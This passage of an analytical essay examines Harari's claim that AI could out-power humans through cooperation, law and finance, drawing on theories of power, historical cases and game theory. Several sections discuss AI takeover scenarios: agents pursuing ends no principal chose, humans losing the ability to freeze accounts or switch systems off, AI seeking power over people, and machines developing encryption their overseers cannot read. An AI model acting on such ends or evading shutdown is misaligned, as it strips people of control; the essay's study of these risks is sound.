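# Could AI systems gain more political and economic power than humans through cooperation, law and finance?

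## Harari's argument and its premises

The argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could gain more power than humans through cooperation, law and finance comes from Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian best known for his book *Sapiens*. In *Nexus* (2024), he retells human history as a history of information networks, from Stone Age bands to the present, and considers what happens when machines join them. Modern societies run on statutes, contracts, companies and money, and Harari thinks that whoever handles these best and can get the most others to cooperate will hold the most power. He suspects that this will be AI, and his argument does not depend on robots or weapons.

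Harari argues that if power depends on how many others in a network cooperate with you, how well you understand law and finance, and how good you are at inventing new laws and financial devices, then "computers are poised to amass far more power than humans". He uses "computers" to mean machines that can pursue goals and make decisions by themselves, which in practice means AI. This central passage is in chapter 6 of *Nexus*, "The New Members" (pp. 206–207), and *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025), a reader's anthology, reproduces it.

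### Power through shared institutions

Harari argues that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating, never from one person alone. In his prologue, he takes issue with two old fables in which one person acquires enormous power: the Greek myth of Phaethon, who borrows the sun god's chariot and loses control of it, and Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who cannot stop an enchanted broom. He gave a more modern example in the 2024 interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* with Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*. The most brilliant physicist in the world cannot build an atom bomb by herself, because she needs miners to dig the uranium, engineers to build the reactor and the centrifuges, and farmers to feed them all. In Harari's view, a story such as a religion, a nation or an ideology keeps these strangers working toward the same goal.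 He adds that the experts in such stories usually give orders to the experts in physics.

Other animals cooperate too, but within limits. Ants cooperate in very large numbers but with little flexibility. Chimpanzees are more flexible, but they rely on personal bonds, and their communities typically number 20 to 60 and rarely reach 150 to 200. Humans cannot form lasting intimate bonds with more than a few hundred others either, yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members, and Harari counts some 8 billion people in the global trade network. He attributes this larger scale to a change about seventy thousand years ago, when *Homo sapiens* became able to tell and believe fictional stories. Two people who knew the same story could then cooperate without ever having met, and any number of people can know a story.

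Some stories bring things into existence as well as bringing people together. A stone exists whatever anyone thinks of it, and a pain exists in one mind, but laws, nations, companies and currencies exist between many minds, in what people tell one another. Harari calls this third kind intersubjective reality. A plainer name is *shared institution*, meaning something that exists because enough people treat it as existing. His favourite example is money. In a December 2024 interview with Bruce Edwards of *F&D*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, he pointed out that nobody can eat a banknote, but a stranger will hand over bread in exchange for one. This works as long as people believe in the currency, and when they stop, everything built on it collapses.

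Writing changed how people make shared institutions. In a village without documents, you own a field if your neighbours agree that it is yours and keep their animals off it. No distant king can remember who owns what in hundreds of villages, so ownership stays local. Once there are deeds and registers, documents determine who owns a field, and an archive can establish ownership across all the villages it covers. Human memory no longer limits how many such facts a society can maintain. In a passage from page 46 quoted in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, Harari describes the ability of computers to create shared institutions as an extension of the power of clay tablets and pieces of paper.

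### Why computers are "members"

Harari argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can make decisions itself, such as which text to print, which loan to grant or which target to hit. He calls clay tablets, printing presses and atom bombs tools because people have to read the tablet, choose what the press prints and pick the city to bomb. Networks used to consist of people linked by stories and documents. In his view, AI has now joined them as a "member", by which he means a participant that makes decisions and originates ideas.

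The Bible could not interpret itself or decide which texts belonged in it, so the rabbis and church councils who did those jobs held the real power. An AI system, however, can write a scripture and also select, explain and update it. According to the chapter notes in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, another reader's collection of extracts, Harari concludes that no human would need to mediate between the text and the believers. He also expects chains in which computers deal only with other computers. He illustrates this with an experiment at Google Brain, a research group at Google, that used three programs nicknamed Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice and Bob had to exchange encrypted messages and scored when Eve failed to break the code in time. After about fifteen thousand exchanges, they had a code that Eve could not break, although the engineers had taught them nothing about encryption.

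Harari gives most weight to the example of Facebook in Myanmar. Facebook's managers gave its recommendation algorithms the goal of increasing user engagement. In the years before the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017, the algorithms learned by trial and error that outrage keeps people watching, and they promoted it. Harari cites an estimate that 53 percent of the videos watched in Myanmar had started playing automatically. He puts most of the blame on humans, above all the military chiefs and the preachers of hatred, and some on Facebook's engineers and executives. But he also assigns the algorithms a share, perhaps one percent, because nobody had ordered them to spread outrage.

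Harari anticipates the objection that the algorithms only carried out code that engineers wrote and a business model that executives chose. He replies that soldiers have a genetic code they did not write and orders they did not give, yet they still make decisions of their own. He also does not think a decision-maker must be conscious. He defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals and consciousness as the ability to experience feelings such as pain or love, and his argument requires only intelligence. An algorithm with no feelings can still pursue higher engagement and find a way to achieve it that its makers did not foresee.

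The machines Harari has in mind are now called *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act by themselves, for example by sending messages, paying or signing. If somebody tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier, it might write to twenty firms, compare the offers, place an order and pay. A program that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. In the *Noema* interview, Harari speaks of millions and possibly billions of agents in banks, companies, universities and armies. The number matters because his measure of power starts with counting an actor's *cooperating members*, meaning all the people or AI agents whose actions it can coordinate towards one end. An AI system's members could in principle include both people and agents.

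### Inventing laws and financial devices

If human power comes from shared institutions, then skill in working with them is valuable, and Harari thinks computers are unusually well suited to this work. Hardly anyone knows all the tax laws of their own country, and even professional accountants struggle. In a passage from chapter 6 quoted in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he calls computers "bureaucratic natives" that can draft laws, watch for violations and look for loopholes with superhuman efficiency.

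Inventing a law goes further than knowing the existing ones. Someone has to write a rule, and then enough people, including judges and officials, have to treat it as binding. Writing the rule takes skill with language, but getting people to treat it as binding takes cooperation, so the items on Harari's list overlap more than they seem to.

The same goes for finance. A *financial device* is an invented claim or contract that moves money or risk. Suppose a company needs £1,000. It can sell a bond, a promise to pay the buyer, say, £50 a year for ten years and then return the £1,000. Or it can sell a share, which gives the buyer part of any profits the company distributes. A baker who fears that flour will become more expensive can buy a derivative, a contract whose payout depends on the price of something else, in this case wheat. The seller pays the baker if wheat goes up, so the baker has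 passed on the risk. People made these devices up, wrote them down and got others to accept them, and each one let savers, firms or traders cooperate in a way they could not before.

So far, humans have invented every financial device. Harari told Edwards that AIs would now start to invent them too, and that some of these might be impossible for humans to understand, let alone regulate. In that case, an official who wanted to limit a risky contract could not tell what it did.

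Harari himself asks how computers could have a currency or a law of their own, since shared institutions exist because people believe in them and, by his account, computers believe nothing. He answers that belief may not be necessary. When many computers communicate, they can keep track of a thing, exchange it and act on it, and that may be enough to give it effects in the world. He calls the results inter-computer realities and thinks they may become as powerful as the ones humans create through shared belief. He describes this argument as very complicated. He does not regard the outcome as bad in itself, since human inventions of this sort have led to both hospitals and witch hunts.

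### From the 2024 interviews to Davos

Harari has repeated the claim often since *Nexus* came out, but his emphasis has changed. In interviews in 2024, he mostly explained the theory behind it: that cooperation is the human superpower, that AI is an agent rather than a tool, and that finance might be the first field humans can no longer follow. He made the claim in its broadest form in a January 2026 speech at Davos, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Switzerland. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) contains the transcript.

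Harari based the argument in his speech on language. If thinking means putting words in order, he said, then AI already thinks better than many people. He concluded that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", including law, books and religion. This claim is broader than the sentence in *Nexus*, which concerns only law and finance. In the discussion afterwards, he connected it to the older theory. Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can use them, he argued, but building an army requires persuading thousands of strangers to cooperate, and that takes words. He made an exception for feelings that people cannot put into words. He sees no evidence that AI has any, so the place of humans may come to depend on how much they value that side of themselves.

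Harari then asked governments whether they will recognise AIs as legal persons. A *legal person* is any entity, human or not, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It need not have a mind or a body. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a legal person, and so are some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Harari said that treating non-humans as legal persons had been a harmless fiction until now, because human executives, shareholders or trustees made the decisions on their behalf. An AI could make the decisions itself, including managing the bank account, filing lawsuits and operating the corporation. The result would be an *AI-run company*, one in which an AI agent makes the decisions, regardless of any humans named in its legal documents.

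He then asked his listeners to imagine that the United States grants legal personhood to millions of AIs, which start millions of companies and invent financial devices that humans cannot fully understand. Every other country would have to choose between opening its markets to them and cutting itself off from American finance. He warned that in ten years it would be too late to decide, as he thinks it already is for bots on social media. Later in 2026, Argentina and Delaware drafted laws for companies run by AI, and Harari got into a dispute with Argentina's president, Javier Milei.

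In the same session, Harari used two comparisons to explain what he fears. A horse can see a few shiny coins change hands when one person sells it to another, but it cannot grasp what money is. Humans might understand a financial system built by AIs just as poorly. He also compared AIs to the Anglo-Saxons, in a story he warned is part myth. Vortigern, king of the Britons, hired the Anglo-Saxons as mercenaries against the Picts and the Scots. They won his war, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. Harari said leaders understand that a human mercenary may rebel but do not apply the lesson to AI.

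### The seven premises

Listing the steps of Harari's argument separately makes it easier to examine. Harari does not number them, and several come from other parts of the book or from the speech. The list also groups his material a little differently. He separates understanding from inventing, whereas the list has one premise for law and one for finance, each covering both.

1. **Power rests on cooperation, law and finance.** An actor is powerful to the extent that it can coordinate many others and can use and create the institutions through which they cooperate.
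2. **AI can command more cooperating members than humans can.** These may be other AI agents, people, or both.
3. **AI will surpass humans in law.** It will know the rules better, use them better and write new ones that others accept.
4. **AI will surpass humans in finance.** It will be better at managing money and risk, and better at inventing devices that others buy.
5. **AI can hold and use what it gains.** Money, contracts and offices must in some way be at its own disposal, through the law or around it.
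6. **The gains serve ends that no human controls.** If an AI agent does only what its *principal* wants, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, then the principal has the power.
7. **Humans do not or cannot take the gains back.** They have *coercive power*, the ability to compel by force, as through police, armies, confiscation or switching machines off. Either they fail to use it or it no longer works.

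Harari's sentence covers the first four premises. It is a conditional, and its if-clause is premise 1, that power depends on cooperation, law and finance. The sentence does not assert this premise, although his theory of history plainly commits him to something close to it. The step from the if-clause to the then-clause relies on the belief that AI will do better than humans in all three areas, which premises 2, 3 and 4 state.

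A little notation makes the inference visible. For any actor *x*, let *n*(*x*) stand for the number of its cooperating members, *l*(*x*) for its ability in law and *f*(*x*) for its ability in finance. Premise 1 then amounts to this:

power(*x*) = *g*(*n*(*x*), *l*(*x*), *f*(*x*)), where *g* goes up whenever one of the three goes up and the others stay the same.

If AI has the higher value on all three, it has more power, whatever the exact shape of *g*. If AI is far ahead in law and finance but behind in cooperating members, the result depends on how much each counts, and Harari gives no weights. The same problem arises if *g* has a fourth ingredient, such as armed force or control of land and energy, as rival theories of power maintain. Even a lead on all three shows only that AI has "more power". Harari writes "far more", which requires either large leads or small leads that produce large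 differences in power.

It is also unclear whether Harari is comparing individuals or groups. Just before the conditional, he writes that computers could become more powerful *members* than humans, which suggests a comparison between one AI system and one person. The conclusion refers only to "computers" and "humans", which reads more naturally as a comparison of the two groups. The claim about groups is much stronger, because a single AI agent might be more powerful than any single human and still be weaker than a government or a large company, which consists of many humans who cooperate.

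The argument needs premises 5 to 7 because doing something well is different from having power. An AI agent that runs an investment fund might beat every human trader, draft contracts that no lawyer can match and direct thousands of other agents. If the fund's clients own all the profits, the agent has made its clients powerful, and premise 5 is false of it. If the law allows an AI-run company to own the money, but the agent spends it all as the company's human founder wishes, the founder has the power and premise 6 fails. If the agent instead spends the money on ends that no human chose, but a court freezes the accounts and a technician switches the agent off in time, premise 7 fails because the agent's power was temporary.

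Harari addresses each of these, though not in the sentence itself. His question about legal persons concerns premise 5. On premise 6, the Myanmar case and the story of the mercenaries suggest that AI will pursue goals its principals never intended. But at Davos, according to Digital Watch, he said that the AIs arriving in most countries would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States, in which case some humans would be gaining power over others. On premise 7, his warnings about a ten-year deadline and about finance that nobody can understand are reasons to think that humans may lose the ability to intervene. He does not treat that as settled, since he asked the leaders in the room for a decision.

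If all seven premises held on a large enough scale, the outcome would be *human disempowerment*, in which humans collectively lose the ability to decide what happens to them. The first four premises could be true without human disempowerment. If AI did nearly all legal and financial work, and did it better than any human, people might still own the proceeds, set the aims and be able to shut the AI down.

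## What power is, and whether cooperation, law and finance explain it

Harari's first premise makes power depend on cooperation, law and finance. The sentence in *Nexus* does not define power, and how strong the premise looks depends on the definition. On one well-known account, its claim about cooperation is close to true by definition. On others, the premise omits armed force, which has decided many struggles in which people skilled in law and finance faced people with soldiers.

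### Getting one's way against resistance

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. An AI agent that pays a company's bills for years has proved useful, but nobody can tell whether it has power in Weber's sense until somebody tries to stop a payment.

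Power in this sense is the probability *p*(*x*, *a*, *R*) that actor *x* achieves aim *a* despite resistance from everyone in group *R*. It therefore depends on what the actor wants and who resists. For a landlord who wants to raise rents, *p* may be close to 1 if one tenant objects and close to 0 if the whole city stops paying rent. So no actor has a single amount of power, and the claim that computers will have more power than humans is incomplete without the aims and the groups resisting them.

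Power in Weber's sense is also distinct from capability, wealth and influence. Capability is being able to do a task; a chess program can play better than any human and still have no power. Wealth is a stock of goods and claims that other people respect, and it gives power only while they continue to respect it. Influence is an effect on what others do, without the means to compel them. Each can be a basis of power, but someone can have plenty of any of them and still lose a conflict.

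Weber also distinguished power in general from authority, the legitimate ability to have one's commands obeyed. A big bank might dominate its market so completely that it can force smaller banks into a cartel, but Weber did not count this alone as authority. The bank would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders and expect them to obey because they were orders, whatever the content. Weber held that skill in discussion, sporting talent and erotic attractiveness do not amount to authority by themselves either. So an AI system that argues better than anyone has influence, but it would need something more before people had to obey it.

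Part of Weber's theory supports Harari. Commanding large numbers of people normally takes a staff to carry out the commands, and Weber thought a staff held together only by pay or personal advantage is unstable. Its members usually also have to believe that the ruler has a right to rule, which is a shared story in Harari's sense. But Weber deliberately left the basis of power open, and his definition doesn't rank cooperation, law and finance above force.

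### Power that lasts only while people accept it

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, comes much closer to Harari. She rejected the tradition that treats power as a matter of who commands whom, and defined it instead as the human ability to act in concert. In her account, power belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. A person is "in power" when a number of people have empowered them to act in their name. She distinguished power from violence, which relies on tools and can, up to a point, work without many people.

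Arendt's best evidence that weapons alone don't decide who rules is that revolutions sometimes succeed, even though governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects. She argues that a government's advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to shoot. When they stop obeying, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours in the Hungarian uprising of 1956. During the French crisis of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals, which Arendt says he would never have had to do if giving orders had been enough.

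If power consists of acting together, as Arendt held, the cooperation part of Harari's premise needs little evidence. But power in this sense does not guarantee victory. Arendt thought violence could always destroy power but never create it, and that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. Her definition therefore leaves open Weber's question of who gets their way. She also described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", a description that would closely fit Harari's machine bureaucrats, and thought it the most tyrannical kind of government because no one is left to answer for what happens.

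The philosopher John Searle explains how acceptance produces power in *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*. Institutions depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money in the United States, and a person who meets certain conditions counts as its president. Others then recognise rights and duties attached to the paper or the person, though neither has changed physically. Searle calls these rights and duties deontic powers, and they last only while people go on recognising them. He therefore holds that political power always comes from below, even in a dictatorship. He thinks communism in Europe and apartheid in South Africa both collapsed when large numbers of people withdrew their acceptance.

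Searle contrasts money with office. The rich have power over the poor because the poor want what the rich can pay. An office also gives reasons to act to people who want nothing from its holder. Many Americans did not want George W. Bush as president, and some thought he had got the job illegitimately, but nearly all of them kept recognising his powers. An AI agent with a large bank balance would have the power that comes from money, but to have the kind that comes from office, it would need a status that people felt bound by.

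Searle's account supports Harari on the role of language, because a status exists only if people have words or symbols to represent it. But it counts against the idea that computers could have their own currency without believing in anything. Searle's rough test is whether a thing could exist in a world without conscious agents, as gravity could but money could not. If he is right, tokens passing between unconscious machines would not be money. They might still affect prices and property in the human world, which would be enough for Harari's argument.

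### The missing ingredient

Searle also rejected the slogan that power grows out of the barrel of a gun. He argued that a lone man with a gun is likely to be among the least powerful members of his community, since guns are socially useful only to an organised group. But he also held that a government, unlike other institutions, must have a monopoly or near monopoly on armed violence because not everyone follows the rules all the time, so acceptance and force seem to depend on each other. *John Searle on the concept of political power* (2011) treats this monopoly as a condition for political institutions to exist at all, and attributes the same view to Weber.

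The sociologist Michael Mann's four-volume history, *The Sources of Social Power*, traces power to control over ideological, economic, military and political sources. According to Hall and Schroeder, in *An Anatomy of Power*, his model is most distinctive for treating military power as a separate source, since social theorists usually use only the other three. In an interview with Jerónimo (2013), *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology*, Mann defined political power as institutionalised rule over a territory, in which coercion is mostly non-lethal and follows rules. He described military power as lethal violence that is meant to kill or terrify and has few rules or none.

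Harari's list of cooperation, law and finance overlaps with three of Mann's four sources of power, but leaves out military power. The shared stories that let strangers cooperate are ideological power, law is largely political and finance is economic, although Mann's economic power also includes mines, factories and farms. Mann no longer believes that any one source is primary overall. He thinks each has its own logic and can matter most in a particular time and place. If so, no general rule connects Harari's three ingredients to power, and they may explain it in London in 1995 but not in a country at war.

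Harari has a good reply, which is the one he gave at Davos: an army is itself a feat of cooperation. A crude bit of notation shows how far it goes. Let *s*(*x*) be the number of people willing to use force for actor *x*, and *w*(*x*) the destructive capacity each of them has. The force at the actor's disposal is then roughly

*c*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) × *w*(*x*).

If nobody will fight, *s* is zero and even the best weapons are useless, as Arendt observed about Hungary. Since the fighters are among the actor's cooperating members, Harari's formula already includes force through *n*(*x*), the count of members. But *n* is the same for a thousand accountants as for a thousand soldiers, and it does not measure their weapons. The formula needs at least to distinguish members by what they can do.

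Arendt wrote that robot soldiers would break this link, because they could let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased, and power would then lose its advantage over violence. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz applies this to drones. He grants that people still have to build, program and maintain them, but he thinks an electrician can justify that work far more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting dissenters. If machines did the fighting, *s* would matter less, whoever controlled them, and Harari's argument from cooperation would explain less of who holds power.

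### Law as borrowed force

Harari could accept all this and still say that skill in law and finance gives access to force, because courts and police act on legal documents. Katharina Pistor, a law professor at Columbia, explains how this works in *Empire of Law*, the opening chapter of *The Code of Capital* (2019). She argues that capital consists of an asset and a legal code. The asset can be land, a debt, an idea or digital code. Lawyers turn it into capital using a few tools: contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law.

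Suppose a company fails owing £1 million to each of two lenders, with only a £1 million warehouse left. If neither lender has any special right, they get half each. If one lender's lawyer had secured a mortgage on the warehouse, that lender gets the full £1 million. Pistor calls this advantage *priority*. The law can also give an asset *durability*. For example, a corporation can outlive its shareholders because their personal creditors can't seize its property. *Universality* means that the rights bind strangers as well as the people who signed the contract. *Convertibility* lets the holder exchange the asset for state money when there are no private buyers left.

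These techniques are very flexible. A freelancer can set up a company, contribute her own labour to it and take dividends instead of a salary, often at a lower tax rate. In the United States, lenders once accepted enslaved people as collateral, and when abolition ended the legal claim, the owners lost what the law had let them treat as an asset. Pistor argues that changing the legal code creates and destroys fortunes without changing what it applies to. This is probably the best support available for Harari's view that legal and financial ability are sources of power. He was also right to mention them together, since most financial devices exist only because the law recognises them.

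But Pistor argues that none of this works without a state. A contract needs no police while every debtor pays on time, but when there is too little to go round, someone has to make the losers give way, and the unsecured lender in the example has a strong financial reason to resist. She acknowledges that communities have often enforced their own rules by shaming or expelling offenders, but replies that this works best among people with similar assets, who may each need the others' help one day. As claims become more unequal, promises of mutual help lose value and the holders depend more on coercion. Pistor writes in *Capital's global rule* that capital "piggybacks on and at times hijacks" the state's coercive power.

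Owners of capital no longer depend on any particular state, as Pistor explains in her summary of the book. They need some states to supply the law and others to enforce it, and much of the world's financial capital uses the law of England or New York. The authorities don't check each new legal scheme. Somebody usually has to sue, and by the time a court strikes a scheme down, it may have made its inventors rich. A skilled legal actor can therefore use a good deal of state force, but it cannot count on that force against the states that supply it, as two organisations with charters, money and privileges learned.

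### The Knights Templar

The Knights Templar began around 1119 as a small religious order that protected Christian pilgrims in the Holy Land. Its members swore poverty, but the order became rich. According to History Today's *Knights Templar Arrested in France*, it acquired large estates in France, England and Spain and could move gold safely through its military network. Kings and merchants deposited treasure with it, and its London house offered credit across borders. Most members were priests and serving brothers rather than knights, and many did work that bankers do today. In 1139 Pope Innocent II gave the order an unusual legal privilege by exempting it from tithes and placing it directly under the papacy, outside the control of local bishops.

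By Harari's criteria this was a formidable organisation. Its members in many countries trusted one another because they shared a faith, and it was ahead of most rulers in finance, including Philip IV of France, who owed it money he could not easily repay. TheCollector's *Why King Philip IV Destroyed the Knights Templar* describes his treasury as almost bankrupt. Convicting the order of heresy would let him seize its land and cancel the debt. On 14 September 1307 he sent sealed letters to officials throughout France, ordering them to detain every Templar before dawn on 13 October, and his men arrested many of them in their beds.

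The Templars' legal privilege failed soon afterwards. Pope Clement V was furious that Philip had ignored his authority, but on 22 November he ordered every Christian monarch to arrest the Templars as well, according to a history reposted by RallyPoint. He disbanded the order in 1312, a date that JURIST's *Knights Templar arrested in France on false charges* (2010) also gives. Two years later its last grand master, Jacques de Molay, was burned at the stake in Paris.

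The fall of the Templars in France counts against any version of the premise in which finance and legal privilege are enough by themselves. The French king, who was nearly bankrupt and owed the Templars money, destroyed the order, and its papal privileges protected it only as far as the pope was willing to defend them. In Aragon, the Templars had the same privileges but also held strong castles, and some of them resisted royal sieges for more than a year.

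But Philip had more than soldiers. He had the sort of obedient staff Weber thought a ruler needs. His officials kept a secret for a month, then acted on the same morning all over a large kingdom. He also used the law against the Templars, since a charge of heresy brought in the Inquisition and made it dangerous to defend them. And he had far more people cooperating with him than the order did, with much of its fighting force away in Cyprus. Harari's formula could therefore have predicted the result if it gave enough weight to numbers and little to finance, because anyone judging mainly by finances in 1306 would have expected the Templars to win.

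### The English East India Company

The second case is more favourable to Harari. On the last day of 1600, Elizabeth I granted a group of London merchants a charter. It made them a legal person and gave them a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. They raised money by selling shares, at first for separate voyages and from 1657 in a permanent fund, so the company could plan beyond the patience of any one investor. Under Charles II, further charters allowed it to coin money, keep troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. (Its Dutch rival had similar rights, and Milei has cited that company as a model.)

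A right to make war is of little use to the weaker side. In 1686 the East India Company attacked the Mughal empire, which then ruled most of India, and lost so badly that its envoys had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. By 1757 Mughal authority had crumbled, and the company won at Plassey in Bengal, where about 3,000 of its soldiers under Robert Clive faced an army many times larger. Clive had already made an agreement with Mir Jafar, an opposing commander who wanted the throne, and a powerful Indian banking house supported the plot. Much of the larger army never joined the fight.

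In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Taxes paid for soldiers, who conquered more land, which yielded more taxes. By the early nineteenth century the company had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian, and ruled much of the subcontinent.

The British state took all this away in stages, without fighting the company. When the company ran out of cash in 1772, it asked the government for a loan, and Parliament attached conditions. An act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. Parliament abolished the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and ended its commercial business in 1833, after which it was in effect a government with shareholders. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied. The company petitioned Parliament to let it survive, but Parliament passed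 an act in 1858 that transferred its territory and army to the Crown.

For about a century, the company did what Harari expects of AI. It started with a document and a way of selling shares, and ended up with land and soldiers. It acquired force late, mostly by buying it. This case counts against the claim that skill in law and finance can never lead to coercive power.

The end of the East India Company supports Pistor, because an army of 200,000 could not protect the company from the legislature that had made it legal. Its charter had to be renewed, its directors lived within reach of British courts, and its officers were mostly British subjects who would not have fought their own country to protect its profits. The mutiny shows a second weakness, one Arendt would have looked for, since the army gave the company power only as long as the soldiers obeyed.

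Two cases cannot settle a general claim, especially when the state wins in both. States with better weapons sometimes lose, as they did in the revolutions Arendt describes. But premise 1 should be amended to say that cooperation, law and finance are real sources of power, and that they can be used to buy or borrow force. How long that power lasts depends on whether those who supply the force, or the legal permission to use it, can withdraw that support.

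### More power than whom?

Harari does not say whether he is comparing individuals or groups, so his conclusion can be read in at least three ways. Premise 1 supports some of these readings more strongly than others.

1. **More than any one person.** Some AI system could get its way more often, and against more opposition, than any single human acting alone.
2. **More than any human organisation.** Some AI system, or a group of them acting together, could prevail over any company or government.
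3. **More than all humans together.** AI systems could get their way even if the whole of humanity resisted.

The first reading is easy to satisfy. The East India Company had more power than any private person in its time, and a large AI-run company might one day have more than any private person now, even if a court could dissolve it. The second reading is hard to satisfy without force, because governments have armies and can change the law. Neither the Templars nor the East India Company satisfied it against the states they depended on, although the East India Company did so many times against states in India.

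Under the third reading, which seems the most demanding, *R* would contain some eight billion people. But humanity has never acted as one body, and the resisters who matter are the ones who join forces. The company was never stronger than the population of India. It only had to be stronger than whatever alliance formed against it at a given moment, and many Indians fought on its side. AI systems could likewise take control of human affairs without satisfying the third reading, if people were divided enough. Conversely, an AI system more powerful than every existing government might still lose to an alliance formed later.

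### Gaining power and taking it away

AI could gain great power without humans losing theirs. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues that people often assume otherwise because "power" has two meanings: *power-to*, the ability to do things, and *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not. You lose something when someone gains illegitimate power over you. But when a researcher finds a cure for cancer and grows rich, both the researcher and the patients gain power to do things.

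The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this is an argument about power-to, the ability to do things. Harari's premise mixes power-to with power over others. Understanding tax law is an ability to do things, whereas directing the members of a cooperating group may involve power over them.

Bales describes two ways in which AI's gain could become humanity's loss. First, AI systems might seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Such systems would have to be strong enough to control humans but still have some use for them or something to fear from them. The loss to humans would be clearest if force worked better than trade, which is far from certain, because fighting is risky and people would have AI systems on their side. Second, AI systems might take resources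 that people need, whether or not humans were useful or threatening. In both cases, Bales thinks the worst outcomes are likely only if some systems have goals so large in scale and so long-term that no amount of resources is enough. He considers the existing arguments for that speculative.

He also distinguishes three kinds of loss people might suffer. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over them. *Incapacitation* means that they can no longer build decent lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement*, the closest of the three to human disempowerment as defined earlier, means that humans no longer have a say in the direction of civilisation.

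The danger Harari describes, a financial and legal system that people can no longer follow, does not quite match either of the two ways. Bales mentions a similar danger at the start of his paper, a world that AI has made too complex for humans to understand and shape. He counts it as a form of disempowerment but sets it aside to concentrate on AI systems that actively seize power. In Harari's version no system has to seize anything, so questions about force and insatiable goals matter less. People could have well-paid jobs at AI-run companies and comfortable homes, and still have no say in where the economy was going.

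## Whether AI systems can cooperate with one another better than people do

Premise 2 is that AI can command more cooperating members than humans can, where members include both people and other AI agents. Agents are easier to study, because researchers can put hundreds of them into a game with fixed rewards and count how often they cooperate. In theory, software has some large advantages over people in cooperating, but in experiments AI agents often fail to use them. They do best when agreements are binding.

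### What cooperation costs

Suppose ten crews fish the same lake, and all of them would earn more in the long run if each caught less. The crews have to find one another and bargain over quotas, which can take months if everyone exaggerates their needs. Then somebody has to monitor the catches, because if nine crews keep to their quotas, the lake stays well stocked and the tenth is tempted to take more than its share. Economists call this free riding. People deal with it through meetings, lawyers, inspectors and courts, and the expense tends to grow with the group, since each member knows a smaller share of the others.

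Copying AI systems removes most of the work of finding partners. A firm that needs a thousand more accountants has to recruit and train them, but it can add a thousand AI agents by paying for the computers to run them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training a system over millions of copies.

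The Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates how many copies of an advanced AI system could run at once. It assumes that the first system able to do almost any remote job arrives around 2036, and that training it costs far more than running it. The computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate rests on cost projections for a system nobody had built, so it is useful mainly as a rough indication of scale.

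Bargaining could also become much faster. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) gives the example of a blogger who wanted to use a copyrighted picture but gave up because it would take too long to find out whether the owner would allow it for a reasonable price. Two AI systems with a standard procedure could settle the price within seconds. The post also suggests that AI systems might exchange their internal representations of an idea directly, whereas people have to compress it into words.

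Speed doesn't help when bargainers hide what they would accept. Suppose some goods cost a seller £50 to supply and are worth either £60 or £100 to the buyer, with equal probability, but the seller doesn't know which. If the seller asks £99, the sale goes through half the time and earns £24.50 on average. If the seller asks £59, it always goes through but earns only £9. So the seller asks £99, and half the time there is no deal, although both sides would have gained from a price of £55. A cleverer seller would do the same. Hammond and colleagues attribute such failures to incentives and therefore do not expect general progress in AI to remove them.

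Hammond and colleagues cite DiGiovanni and Clifton, who argue that AI systems may be able to prove private information, such as how much they value something, more easily than people can, because others can inspect their code. Such proof could prevent failed sales. If a buyer who valued the goods at £60 could prove it, that buyer would, and the seller could infer that anyone who offered no proof would pay £99. The seller could then offer each buyer a price they would accept, and every sale would go through.

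### The shadow of the next round

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of free riding between two players. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are one player's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| You defect | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

You earn more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for the other player, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 by cooperating.

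Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *δ* of another one, and that both players follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

A player who cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every round after that, which comes to *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if

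*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

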